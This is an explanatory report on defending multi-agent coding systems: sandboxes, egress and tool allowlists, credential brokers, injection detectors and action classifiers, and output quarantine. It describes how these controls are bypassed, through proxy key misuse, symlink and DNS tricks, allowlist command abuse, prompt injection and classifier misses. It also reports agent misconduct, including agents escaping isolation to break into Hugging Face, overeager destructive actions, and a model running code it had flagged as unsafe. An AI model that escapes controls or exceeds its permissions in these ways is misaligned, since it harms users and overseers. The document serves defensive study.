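Anthropic now describes an allowlist as a grant of capabilities, in which each approved domain gives the agent every function reachable there. The eight workers' allowlist has only one entry, the package registry their tests need, but public registries also accept uploads from anyone with an account. A worker with a stranger's key could use that upload function much as Claude used the file service. Allowing a code-hosting site would be riskier because it offers many more ways to publish text.

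Anthropic fixed the flaw with a second proxy, which intercepts traffic to the Anthropic API. It forwards a request only if the request carries the session token that Cowork issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material themselves, which closes another route of attack.

The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's reason is that its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, while the virtual machine can identify its own token. However, an attacker who gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to tamper with the proxy. The fix also covers only one domain, so someone has to do the same analysis for every other entry on the list.

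Prasakis's SideKernel makes the same exception. Its internet cutoff switch leaves api.anthropic.com reachable so that Claude can keep working. SideKernel therefore needs the same check on whose key a request carries.

A proxy can impose narrower rules than a list of domains. Sandlock can restrict requests by method and path, so a rule could let a worker download packages from a registry but not upload them. To apply such rules to encrypted traffic, which is nearly all web traffic, the proxy must decrypt each request, and the programs in the sandbox must accept a special certificate. Claude Code's built-in proxy does not decrypt traffic. Workers could instead use a read-only copy of the registry, but that gives them another piece of software to attack, as OpenAI found with its package proxy.

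### Names that lead somewhere else

The Cowork proxy approved a hostname that covered more than its designers intended. File checks can go wrong in a similar way because of symbolic links. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another path, and a program that opens the link gets whatever is at that path. Suppose a harness allows access only inside a workspace folder, which contains a link called notes that points to the user's key folder. If the harness checks the path before following the link, the path passes and the harness opens the keys. Anthropic's engineers warn that the software has to resolve the link first and then check where it leads.

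Even that order leaves a short gap, because another process might replace the link after the check but before the file is opened. Sandlock avoids this by leaving path decisions to Landlock, where the kernel checks the access itself and no separate program has to read the path first.

Hostnames have a similar gap, because after the proxy approves a name, whoever controls the domain can change the numerical address it points to, perhaps to that of a machine on the company's internal network. This is called DNS rebinding. Sandlock looks up each permitted name once, at the start, and keeps the result. Codex looks up a name before allowing it and blocks names that lead to private addresses, though OpenAI says this reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

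A program in the sandbox can also give a false hostname in a request. Claude Code's proxy relies on the name the program supplies, and Anthropic acknowledges that a program could use this to reach a server that is not on the list. Anthropic advises users who need a stronger guarantee to install a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

### Can an ordinary virtual machine hold a capable model?

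Anthropic reports that hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp have been dependable across its products, and that the part that failed in Cowork was an allowlist proxy its engineers had written. It recommends using established isolation software wherever possible, because attackers have tested that software for years. The reasoning is sound, but Anthropic's record is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because attackers usually take the easiest way out and may not have needed to attack the hypervisor if they could get through the proxy.

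The opposing argument is that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can no longer contain a model with strong cyber skills. Hypervisors gained their reputation for security when the attackers were people, for whom finding a new flaw is slow and expensive. A model that can search day and night, in many copies at once, makes the search much cheaper, and there is no patch for a flaw that no one has reported. In tests, capable models have broken out of some sandboxes.

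Prasakis points to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents reached the internet from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that account, the agents got past the outbound traffic controls by finding and exploiting a chain of vulnerabilities. The incident gives some support to both sides. The agents found the chain without human help, as the pessimists fear, but the controls they defeated were network controls, which is also where Anthropic had its failure.

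Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the attacker. The eight workers face strangers who plant text in bug reports to misdirect a model that is otherwise fixing bugs. A patched virtual machine with a short, well-examined allowlist is strong protection against that. A laboratory that switches off a model's safeguards to measure how well it can hack is asking the model to look for exactly these flaws, so relying on a default virtual machine alone would be unwise.

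Wang and Zheng leave kernel vulnerabilities out of their tool's scope and recommend a microVM when hostile parties share a machine. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* likewise recommends isolated computing such as virtual machines, with separate environments for workloads that must not share data. Under this advice, each of the eight workers would need its own virtual machine if a worker that has read a hostile bug report must be kept from reaching the others' files.

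### How many developers use a sandbox?

The best available figure on how many people use isolation environments with AI coding agents comes from a small online survey by Prasakis. Of the 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38%) were using an isolation environment at the time, seven had used one and stopped, and 35 had never used one.

Prasakis treats the survey as an informal signal. The respondents came from Prasakis's professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and online groups at Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. Such people are probably more likely than most to use a sandbox, so Prasakis expects the true rate of sandbox use to be considerably lower.

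The survey may also err in the other direction and overstate how many agents run with no sandbox at all. Of the 35 respondents who had never used an isolation environment, seven said one reason was that the sandbox built into their coding agent was sufficient, so at least some respondents did not count built-in sandboxes.

Of the 35 agent users who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered one, 11 knew of no good option, and four had looked into it and found it too difficult. Among the 33 current and former users, eight complained of having to set up their tools and logins again, eight of trouble with networking, and seven of slow or difficult file sharing. SideKernel addresses these complaints by mounting the current folder automatically and copying in the user's Claude skills and plugins. Better tools do little for people who have never considered a sandbox. Turning sandboxes on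 by default would reach them, but 59 of the 68 agent users in the survey used Claude Code, where the sandbox is off by default.

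## What does limiting a worker's tools and credentials prevent?

Tool and credential limits can prevent worker 3 from deleting a branch on a code-hosting site while still letting it read bug reports there. A sandbox that allows contact with the site usually can't distinguish between those requests. The harness can give the worker a tool for reading reports and none for deleting branches, and the site can issue a read-only credential. The tool limit works only if the harness controls every way the worker could take an action, but the credential limit applies whichever program sends the request, because the site checks the credential.

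### How the harness applies a tool allowlist

A tool allowlist is the list of tools, and sometimes arguments, that an agent may use. In Claude Code, users write rules that deny a call, ask a person about it or allow it, and the harness checks them in that order. The first match decides, so a narrow permission can't make an exception to a broad ban. If a user bans every command for Amazon's cloud service but allows the one that lists stored files, Claude Code still refuses to list them. This can be annoying, but it prevents a stray permission in the settings from cancelling a ban. The one exception Anthropic documents is that, on a machine without an organisation's settings or login, an installed extension called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

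When a rule bans a whole tool, Claude Code leaves it out of the list of tools the model receives, so an instruction planted in a bug report can't get the model to call it. If the rule bans only some arguments, such as shell commands that begin with "git push", the tool stays on the list and the harness refuses matching calls. The model can then try to write the command another way.

### What a worker gets by default

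Claude Code workers inherit most of the orchestrator's tools, and withholding the rest does little to limit the damage a worker can do. For example, no worker gets the tool for asking the user a question. Background workers also lose some other built-in tools, but they keep the shell, file editing, web access and every MCP tool.

The definition file for a type of worker can list the tools those workers are allowed or the tools they are denied. According to Anthropic, these lists apply to whole tools, so an entry meant to ban only "git push" removes the entire shell. A ban on particular commands has to go in the session's settings, where it applies to the orchestrator and all eight workers, or in a hook attached to that type of worker.

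The file can also fail to restrict the worker. Claude Code ignores field names it doesn't recognise and shows no error, so if the name of the field that bans tools is misspelt, the worker keeps those tools. Turning on persistent memory for a worker automatically gives it tools to read and write files. If the orchestrator's session runs in a mode that skips permission prompts, its workers run in that mode too, whatever their own files specify.

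Codex has similar defaults. OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that a worker inherits the orchestrator's MCP servers unless its file lists others. Users can make a type of worker read-only, as OpenAI does in its example agents for exploring and reviewing code. However, permissions the user sets during a session override the worker's file, so a developer who loosens them to get through a tedious job may also loosen them for every worker that starts afterwards.

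### Why a general shell undoes a narrow list

One of Anthropic's examples is a worker that can read files, search them and run shell commands, but has no editing tool. It can still change files through the shell, a single allowlist entry that gives access to nearly every program on the machine. Similarly, a user can restrict the web-fetching tool to one site, but a worker with a shell can download pages from elsewhere with curl, a standard command-line program, unless a sandbox blocks the connection.

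Rules that match the text of a command give only partial protection. A rule that bans "git push" does not block the command if an option comes between the two words. A rule that allows an environment runner, which starts programs inside a prepared development environment, also allows any command that follows it. Anthropic calls patterns that match a command's arguments fragile, and warns that banning a command does not create a security boundary around the program.

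The same gap exists for files. Claude Code can reach a file through its built-in file tools or through the shell, and a control on one does not automatically cover the other, according to guidance from the University of Vermont. Claude Code applies a ban on reading .env to its file tools and to shell commands it recognises, such as cat, which prints a file. The ban doesn't stop a Python script that opens the file itself, so a sandbox must also block access to the file.

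Pirch and colleagues recommend narrow interfaces for sensitive operations instead of unrestricted commands. For worker 3, that could mean a tool that runs the test suite and accepts no arguments. This restriction prevents many accidents, but worker 3 can also edit the tests, and running them executes whatever code it has put there. A coding worker with an editor and a test runner can therefore run almost any program, even without a shell, and only the sandbox limits what that program can do.

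### Penetration tests of two agent products

In a penetration test, security specialists attack a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two such tests that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on unnamed proprietary agent products.

One product was much like the eight-worker example. When a developer tagged a bug report on GitHub, one or more agents read the report, its comments and a copy of the repository, and a judging step chose the best diagnosis. Other agents could then write a patch for a developer to review. The agents had functions for browsing files and a terminal tool with an allowlist of commands. The product's developers based the list on commands that agents often used in benchmark tests, left out those they considered dangerous, and banned certain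 command options.

The allowlist failed because it included sed, which edits text, and find, which searches for files. Both have lesser-known features that run other programs. The order of the checks made this worse, because a command that matched the allowlist skipped the denylist, whereas Claude Code checks its denylist first. As a result, a stranger who could only open a bug report could get the assistant to run arbitrary commands once a developer tagged the report. The developer was unlikely to notice the stranger's instructions, because they could be hidden in formatting that the model received but the web page did not display.

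The assistant's excess privileges then made the damage much larger. Its container could connect to an outside server and reach internal resources, including cloud storage with copies of other repositories that used the assistant. An agent fixing a bug in one repository does not need those copies.

The other product was a platform where users built chatbot agents from ready-made tools. Users could also run code on the company's servers through a Python interpreter or by adding custom tools. In one test, the model identified a piece of code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. A debugging feature could also run custom tools without involving the model, which bypassed any safety training the model had. The container had unrestricted outbound network access and held certificates and the addresses of internal services. Its storage also kept data between sessions, so one user might have been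 able to read another user's data.

Tests of two products cannot show how common these faults are. The testers also had the first product's source code, though Eykholt and colleagues think a determined attacker could have managed without it. The tests do show that commercial development and security reviews can miss basic problems. Eykholt and colleagues recommend sandboxes, fine-grained access control, checks on inputs and outputs, and better logs of agents' actions. They consider role-based permissions insufficient because untrusted text can influence what an agent does in any role. They want each access decision to depend on the context as well, including the user, the repository's owner and the sensitivity of the data.

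### How two harmless tools combine

Suppose worker 3 can read private source files and post comments on a public bug report. It needs the source to fix the bug, and it can use comments to ask the reporter questions. But an attacker could post a comment requesting the contents of a private configuration file as diagnostic information, and the worker might post them. The harness would allow both the read and the post, because it checks each call separately and neither rule covers where a comment's text came from.

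Ten tools make 45 pairs and 20 make 190, so few people will review every pair, let alone longer chains. It is more practical to identify which tools can read private data and which can send text out, and to avoid giving one worker both. Splitting them between workers may not be enough, because worker 3 could copy a private file into a commit message and worker 5 could read the message and post it as a comment. When workers share a channel, it is safest to assume that each has all the others' tools.

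A context-dependent rule, of the kind Eykholt and colleagues recommend, could block public comments after a worker opens a private file. If the whole repository is private, the rule would block almost every comment worker 3 might post, so it is simpler to withhold the comment tool and have a person post any questions.

### An allowlist for worker 3

A reasonable list for a worker that fixes one bug might look like this.

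| Action | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Read and search files | Allow in its own worktree, except for files of secrets |
| Edit files | Allow in its own worktree, but ask before changes to build scripts |
| Run the tests | Allow one fixed command, inside the sandbox |
| Read the bug report and linked pages | Allow |
| Download libraries | Allow from the package registry |
| Run any other shell command | Deny |
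| Post comments, push branches or publish releases | Deny |
| Start further agents | Deny |

The worker leaves its fix in the worktree, and the orchestrator commits it.

In the accident from Anthropic's log, an agent deleted branches on the remote server. Worker 3 is unlikely to make the same mistake because it has no tool for deleting remote branches. It also has no tool that an attacker could use to publish a malicious release. But the tests could still run code that contacts the server directly, and the server would accept its requests if the code found a valid credential. The tool list needs the credential limits below to prevent these two harms reliably.

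Leaks of private source code are harder to prevent. The tool list stops the worker from posting public comments, but a web request can carry stolen code in its URL, and test code can try to upload files. The egress allowlist has to block those routes, and it has the weaknesses that Anthropic found in its own allowlist.

The list doesn't stop a worker from writing a security hole into its bug fix. The worker's job is to edit the code, and tool rules can't block a subtly bad edit while allowing a good one, so someone has to review the change.

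### Credentials as the other half of authority

Removing worker 3's publishing tool does little if its test code can still read the deployment credential from a file. Without the credential, no program can publish. Keeping it out of the sandbox altogether is safest because, as Anthropic points out, nothing inside can then leak it.

In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords. The virtual machine receives a token, a substitute credential with reduced permissions that is valid for one session. Anthropic notes that revoking this token does not affect the user's access. If each of the eight workers had its own token, an administrator could cut off worker 3 and let the others continue. Revoking a developer login shared by all eight would also lock out the developer and the other seven workers.

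Short token lifetimes help as well. If a token lasts an hour and someone steals it after 50 minutes, the thief has 10 minutes to use it. But a program can copy a repository or delete a branch in seconds, so what a token permits matters more than how soon it expires. A token that can only read one repository can't be used to delete anything, even while it is valid.

Some jobs require a powerful credential, which can be held by a broker, a program outside the sandbox. The worker sends the broker an unsigned request, and the broker checks it and, if it is allowed, signs and forwards it. For example, a broker might sign requests to publish a test version and refuse requests to publish to customers. The proxy that Anthropic added to Cowork does part of what a broker does, since it rejects requests that carry a stranger's key, but the session token is still inside the virtual machine.

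A broker prevents theft of the credential but not misuse of it. If the broker signs every release request it receives, a hijacked worker can publish a malicious version without seeing the credential. The broker therefore needs rules that allow only the requests the job requires. The worker never holds the credential, so it has nothing to keep or pass on, and its access ends when the broker stops accepting its requests.

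A limit on a database credential still applies when a rule in the harness fails. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a hook inspects a worker's shell commands and blocks any that would change a database. On macOS and Linux, the hook fails and blocks nothing if its script isn't marked as executable. If the worker has a read-only database account, the database rejects changes from any program using that account. The worker can still read every table the account covers, so if it reads bug reports from strangers, its account should exclude customer records.

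### Tools that change after approval

A tool can change after a user approves it. If an MCP server runs on the user's own machine, a team can read its code and pin the version, so it stays the same until someone updates it. A remote MCP server runs on another company's computers, and that company can change the server's behaviour at any time without a new approval. Claude Code's rules identify MCP tools by name, so a rule that allows all of a server's tools whose names begin with "get" would also cover any such tool the operator adds later.

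Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its directory. It advises users to treat any others as untrusted and to test them on fake data first.

A local server can be riskier than a remote one because it can often read the user's files, while a remote server normally receives only what the agent sends it. Pinning also fails if an attacker can replace the program. Pirch and colleagues describe how a malicious skill could change where the system looks for programs, so that the name of a trusted tool starts a different program. They recommend a fixed register of tools that skills cannot alter. NemoClaw, one of the four agents they examined, stores credentials where the agent cannot access them directly but still allows this kind of redirection.

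Neither pinning nor an audit protects against hostile text in the data that a connector fetches, such as a planted README. Anthropic warns that once such text has misled an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Limiting the connector in advance is therefore worthwhile. Worker 3's connector needs to read bug reports but doesn't need to write to the repository.

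### Do narrow permissions make agents less useful?

People use agents partly because agents can work out for themselves how to solve a problem. If worker 3 discovers that its bug comes from a setting in the test database, it may need a tool that nobody thought to include. Detailed rules are also hard to get right. Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant whose rules can apply globally or to one agent, session or tool, and follow a complicated order of precedence. They warn that users may weaken the protections, or write a policy that passes an audit but does not do what the users intended.

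This objection is serious for a general assistant, because nobody can predict what its user will ask for next. It is weaker for a worker, since the orchestrator has already defined the job. A missing permission is also less disruptive for a worker. In an unattended Codex run, an action that needs new approval fails, and the orchestrator receives the error. If one of the eight workers needs database access, a person can approve a second attempt for that worker while the other seven stay restricted. The orchestrator should not make that decision alone, because a hostile bug report could have prompted the request.

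Narrow permissions also need not restrict how an agent approaches its task. In *AI agents need boundaries they can't override* (2026), a column for SC Media, the security executive Ziv Karliner gives the example of an agent that reconciles invoices. It may read financial records and propose corrections by any method, but it needs separate authorisation to change a supplier's bank details or issue a payment, even if it concludes that doing so would resolve the discrepancy. Karliner's company sells security for AI agents, so the column is hardly neutral, but the example is a good one. The agent can still analyse the accounts as well as before, and the company using it can give it more records because its mistakes cannot move money.

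Someone still has to write the rules, though reusable settings can reduce that work. *Codex Permission Profiles*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes profiles as reusable sets of file and network rules that the operating system enforces and that several tasks can inherit. A team could write one profile for bug fixes and use it for all eight workers, but any mistake in the profile would then affect all eight.

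## How much do injection detectors and action classifiers catch?

A tool rule treats every permitted call alike. If worker 3 may fetch web pages, the harness will also fetch pages that contain planted instructions. Telling these pages from safe ones requires software that interprets text, usually another language model, and such software makes mistakes.

### Where the two checks sit

An injection detector inspects text on its way into a worker's context. An action classifier inspects a model's proposed tool call before the harness runs it. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with automated checks, uses both. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan.

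Suppose worker 3 opens a web page linked from its bug report. Anthropic's detector scans the page before the model receives it, as it does with files, shell output and replies from external tools. If the text looks like an injection, the detector adds a warning that tells the model to treat the text as suspect and return to the user's request. The model still receives the page, and the warning is only text in its context, so the warning is a suggestion rather than enforcement in Pirch and colleagues' sense.

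If the worker then tries to upload a file, the action classifier can block it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents the agent's explanations from swaying the classifier, and the page that misled worker 3 can't mislead it too. The classifier can still detect that nobody asked for an upload. But it can't trace where a detail came from. If an agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

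Many actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode allows file reads, searches and edits inside the project without a check, on the grounds that version control lets people review the edits later. A worker that writes a security hole into its bug fix therefore gets past auto mode, just as it gets past a tool allowlist.

When an orchestrator delegates a task, its instruction takes the place of the user's message in the worker's session, so anything it requests looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier on the delegation itself, when the classifier can still compare the worker's task with what the user wrote.

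### What auto mode misses

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the same material before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages on real tool calls by its employees, on real cases where Claude went beyond what the user wanted, and on synthetic attempts to send data out.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
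| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic's claim that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions comes from the 17% miss rate in the table. That is roughly nine misses in 52 cases, and with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

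In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly counted the user's request as consent. For example, it may treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each version outweighed the benefits.

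Later tests gave better results. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the August 2026 study, where human testers refused only 13.6%. Anthropic also gave Apollo Research, a British AI safety start-up, two weeks to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks Apollo shared, the miss rate across those attacks and a held-out set fell from 12% to 7%. The new version caught about half of the held-out attacks that the old one had missed. Anthropic never had access to the held-out set, so this is good evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks it had studied.

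*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, produced a far worse figure. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the test used 128 prompts for four routine jobs, such as cleaning up branches and restarting services. The prompts varied in how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 253 actions in auto mode. Of the 142 that went too far, auto mode missed 115, or 81%.

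The 81% and Anthropic's 17% are compatible because the two tests measured different things. The stress test used many vague requests, where consent is hardest to judge. It also counted actions that the classifier never examined. BestHub's figures imply that these made up 51 of the 115 misses, and that the classifier missed 64 of the 91 harmful actions it did examine, or 70%. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human verification, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Even so, a user who gives workers loosely worded tasks should expect auto mode to miss much more than 17%.

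### From one attempt to a hundred

Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt in Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan that measures how easily planted instructions mislead a model. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker can learn from earlier failures, the success rate was 5–6%. These numbers measure the model's own resistance, not how many attacks a separate detector would catch.

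If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The term (1 − p)^n is the probability that every attempt fails. With p = 0.001 and n = 100, it is 0.999^100, or about 0.905, so the attacker has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

That is well above the reported 5–6%. Rounding could explain the difference, since a true rate of 0.06% would also appear as 0.1% and give 5.8% after 100 attempts. But results for other Claude models are also lower than the formula gives. The table's Opus 4.5 results are Gray Swan's, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 results are from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, a safety report published with the model, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting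 Prompt Injection*.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, as reported | Repeated attempts, by the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

The likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks always fail in 99 of 100 scenarios and succeed 10% of the time in the other one. The average success rate on one attempt is 0.1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, an attack has almost certainly succeeded in the vulnerable one, so the overall figure is about 1%, far below 9.5%. Adaptive attacks have the opposite effect, because an attacker who learns from failures has a better chance on later attempts.

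An average can therefore overstate or understate the risk to a particular system. A system that resembles the weak scenario faces a risk much higher than 0.1%, and attackers will look for such systems. The rows of the table also don't form a single trend, because Gray Swan tested the two newer models on a different benchmark from Opus 4.7.

Attack success also depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and an attacker given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser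 agent in 129 scenarios.

An attacker may make far more attempts than a defender can observe. In one of the penetration tests by Eykholt and colleagues, the assistant was open to the public and replied in detail even when an injection failed, so an attacker could practise on a private repository and send the victim only the version that worked. The figure for many attempts is therefore often a better guide than the figure for one.

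Anthropic also commissioned an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, to test whole products. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The average success rate for Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode, so the test could hardly show what auto mode added. The effect of automated review is easier to measure on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on that model succeeded 19.03% of the time in Codex with full access and 5.83% in Auto-review mode, a reduction of about 70%.

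A score of zero in 720 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ten runs of the same scenario are not ten different attacks. If the result is closer to 72 independent tests, a true success rate of 4% would still produce a score of zero about one time in 20. Trajectory Labs also used attacks optimised against Opus 4.7, an older model, so the test doesn't measure how often attacks adapted to the newer models would succeed.

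### False alarms when attacks are rare

Most of a classifier's blocks can be mistakes even if it blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions. Suppose the eight workers take 10,000 actions in total, and ten of those are dangerous. At Anthropic's measured rates, the classifier blocks about eight of the ten. It also blocks 0.4% of the other 9,990, which is about 40 harmless actions. Only about one block in six is correct, and that share depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are.

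| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are justified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |

Auto mode sends each refusal back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. This avoids most of the approval fatigue that would return if a person had to review every block and soon learned to expect false alarms. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to step in, or stops the run if it is unattended.

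The number of actions a classifier blocks is weak evidence of how much harm it has prevented. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a refusal, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is effective. But by the same arithmetic, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal if the false-alarm rate is 0.4%. Most of the refusals at Gusto could therefore be false alarms, and only a review of the blocked actions could show whether they are.

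Injection detectors have the same problem, because very few of the documents that workers read are likely to be hostile. Anthropic's detector adds a warning instead of withholding the page, so a false alarm does little harm. A detector that discarded every suspicious document would stop more attacks, but it might also discard legitimate bug reports about security flaws, which often quote hostile text.

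### When the request comes from the user

In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic used a phishing email to deliver a prompt that led Claude to send out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The email looked like an ordinary request between colleagues, so there was nothing unusual for either injection detectors or action classifiers to catch.

The exercise deceived only one employee, so the 24 successes measure how readily Claude complied. Anthropic notes that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. The request came from the person Claude was working for, and developers often have legitimate reasons to use credentials.

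An injection detector that scans tool results would not have inspected the prompt, because it came from the user. An action classifier would have inspected the upload, but it decides largely by comparing actions with the user's wishes, and the upload matched them. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how agent defences handle excessive permissions, similarly found that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when they placed an instruction in the user's message.

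The sandbox's file and network limits could still have stopped the theft, and so could keeping the credential outside the environment.

Anthropic has since added a category of actions, including sending secrets outside the company, that auto mode is meant never to approve, even at the user's request. This should help against a repeat of the exercise, but the classifier still has to recognise that the data is secret and the destination untrusted. It missed 5.7% of the synthetic thefts in Anthropic's earlier test.

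After the exercise, someone shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack for discussion, and a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The prompt had originally been a direct request from a user, but it could now reach other agents as data. Anthropic added a marker to the discussion so it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Early warnings and boundaries

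Classifiers can stop harmful actions that a sandbox has to permit. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The session had access to do this, so only a check on the action itself could distinguish it from legitimate maintenance. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

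Detectors also need little compute, because a small, fast model can scan text while a larger one does the main task. They don't require a list of forbidden commands for each project, and they can warn people about an attack in progress. If a detector flags a comment that worker 3 has read, an operator can check whether the other seven workers have read it too.

Some people at Anthropic express great confidence in these checks. Willison reports that before Anthropic published the August results, Cat Wu, speaking for the company, said it had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Anthropic is more cautious in its written guidance, which describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox rather than a replacement for one and advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

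A measured catch rate applies only to the attacks in the test, and a real attacker can choose others. The rate may also change with a new model, and if the detector and the worker are built on the same model, the same text may fool both. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, describes a researcher's successful attack on auto mode in which each step looked reasonable by itself. Anthropic relies on firmer limits for its own cyber evaluations. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, they must run in a hardened sandbox that has no internet access by default, and the keys to the model's API are kept outside it.

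How much a team relies on a classifier should depend on how much damage a miss would do. An 83% chance of stopping worker 3 from deleting a scratch branch is probably enough if someone can restore the branch in a minute. If the worker can read the deployment credential, a 99% chance of stopping a theft still lets one attempt in 100 succeed. The team can avoid that risk by keeping the credential out of the worker's environment.

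## How does output quarantine stop one worker's results from steering another?

Suppose worker 3's bug report contains a hostile comment that the injection detector misses. The worker has no publishing tool, so it can do little harm by itself. But it writes a summary for the orchestrator, which can merge branches and give instructions to the other seven workers. If the comment gets worker 3 to report that the maintainers want a release published today, the orchestrator may act on it.

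Output quarantine is meant to prevent this by checking the summary, or reducing it to a safe form, before the orchestrator relies on it.

### Why a summary can be riskier than the page behind it

Anthropic's engineers point out that delegation can improve security, because a worker can read an untrusted page and return structured facts, keeping the raw text out of the orchestrator's context. But if the orchestrator trusts the worker's output more than a raw tool result because it came from the same system, an attacker gains a new route for injection. Anthropic calls this trust escalation. A summary can also hide warning signs, since an odd request in a stranger's comment looks more normal when another agent reports it.

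A similar problem can occur inside a single agent, where text from one tool's result can influence how the agent uses the next tool. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents and found no deliberate protection against this. An operating system, by contrast, gives each program its own memory and lets programs exchange data only through explicit channels.

### A model that acts without reading

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model has the tools but never reads untrusted text, while the quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them. A request to summarise the latest email works like this:

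1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller sends the actual text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

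If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. As an exception to this separation, Willison allows the controller to pass on the quarantined model's answer after checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories.

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) tested a looser version for an email assistant. One agent read the emails and wrote a summary, and another, which could send email, read only the summary. Of 649 replayed attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent, two succeeded against the pair. When a single agent instead had to put each email into a structured format before acting, 92 succeeded. With both measures, none did.

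Separating the tools clearly accounted for most of the improvement. However, injected content still reached 63.7% of the summaries in the version with both measures, so the perfect score depended on the second agent not acting on that content. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks written for two agents, and an attacker who knew about the second agent would try to get a message to it.

### How CaMeL checks where a value came from

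The quarantined model can still return false answers when the untrusted text is hidden from the privileged model. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison describes a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in the dual-LLM pattern. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model's plan is correct, but the document goes to the attacker.

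*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* introduced CaMeL, a system that tracks the origin of each value. Before it receives any outside data, CaMeL's privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. If the user asks it to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder, the program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder.

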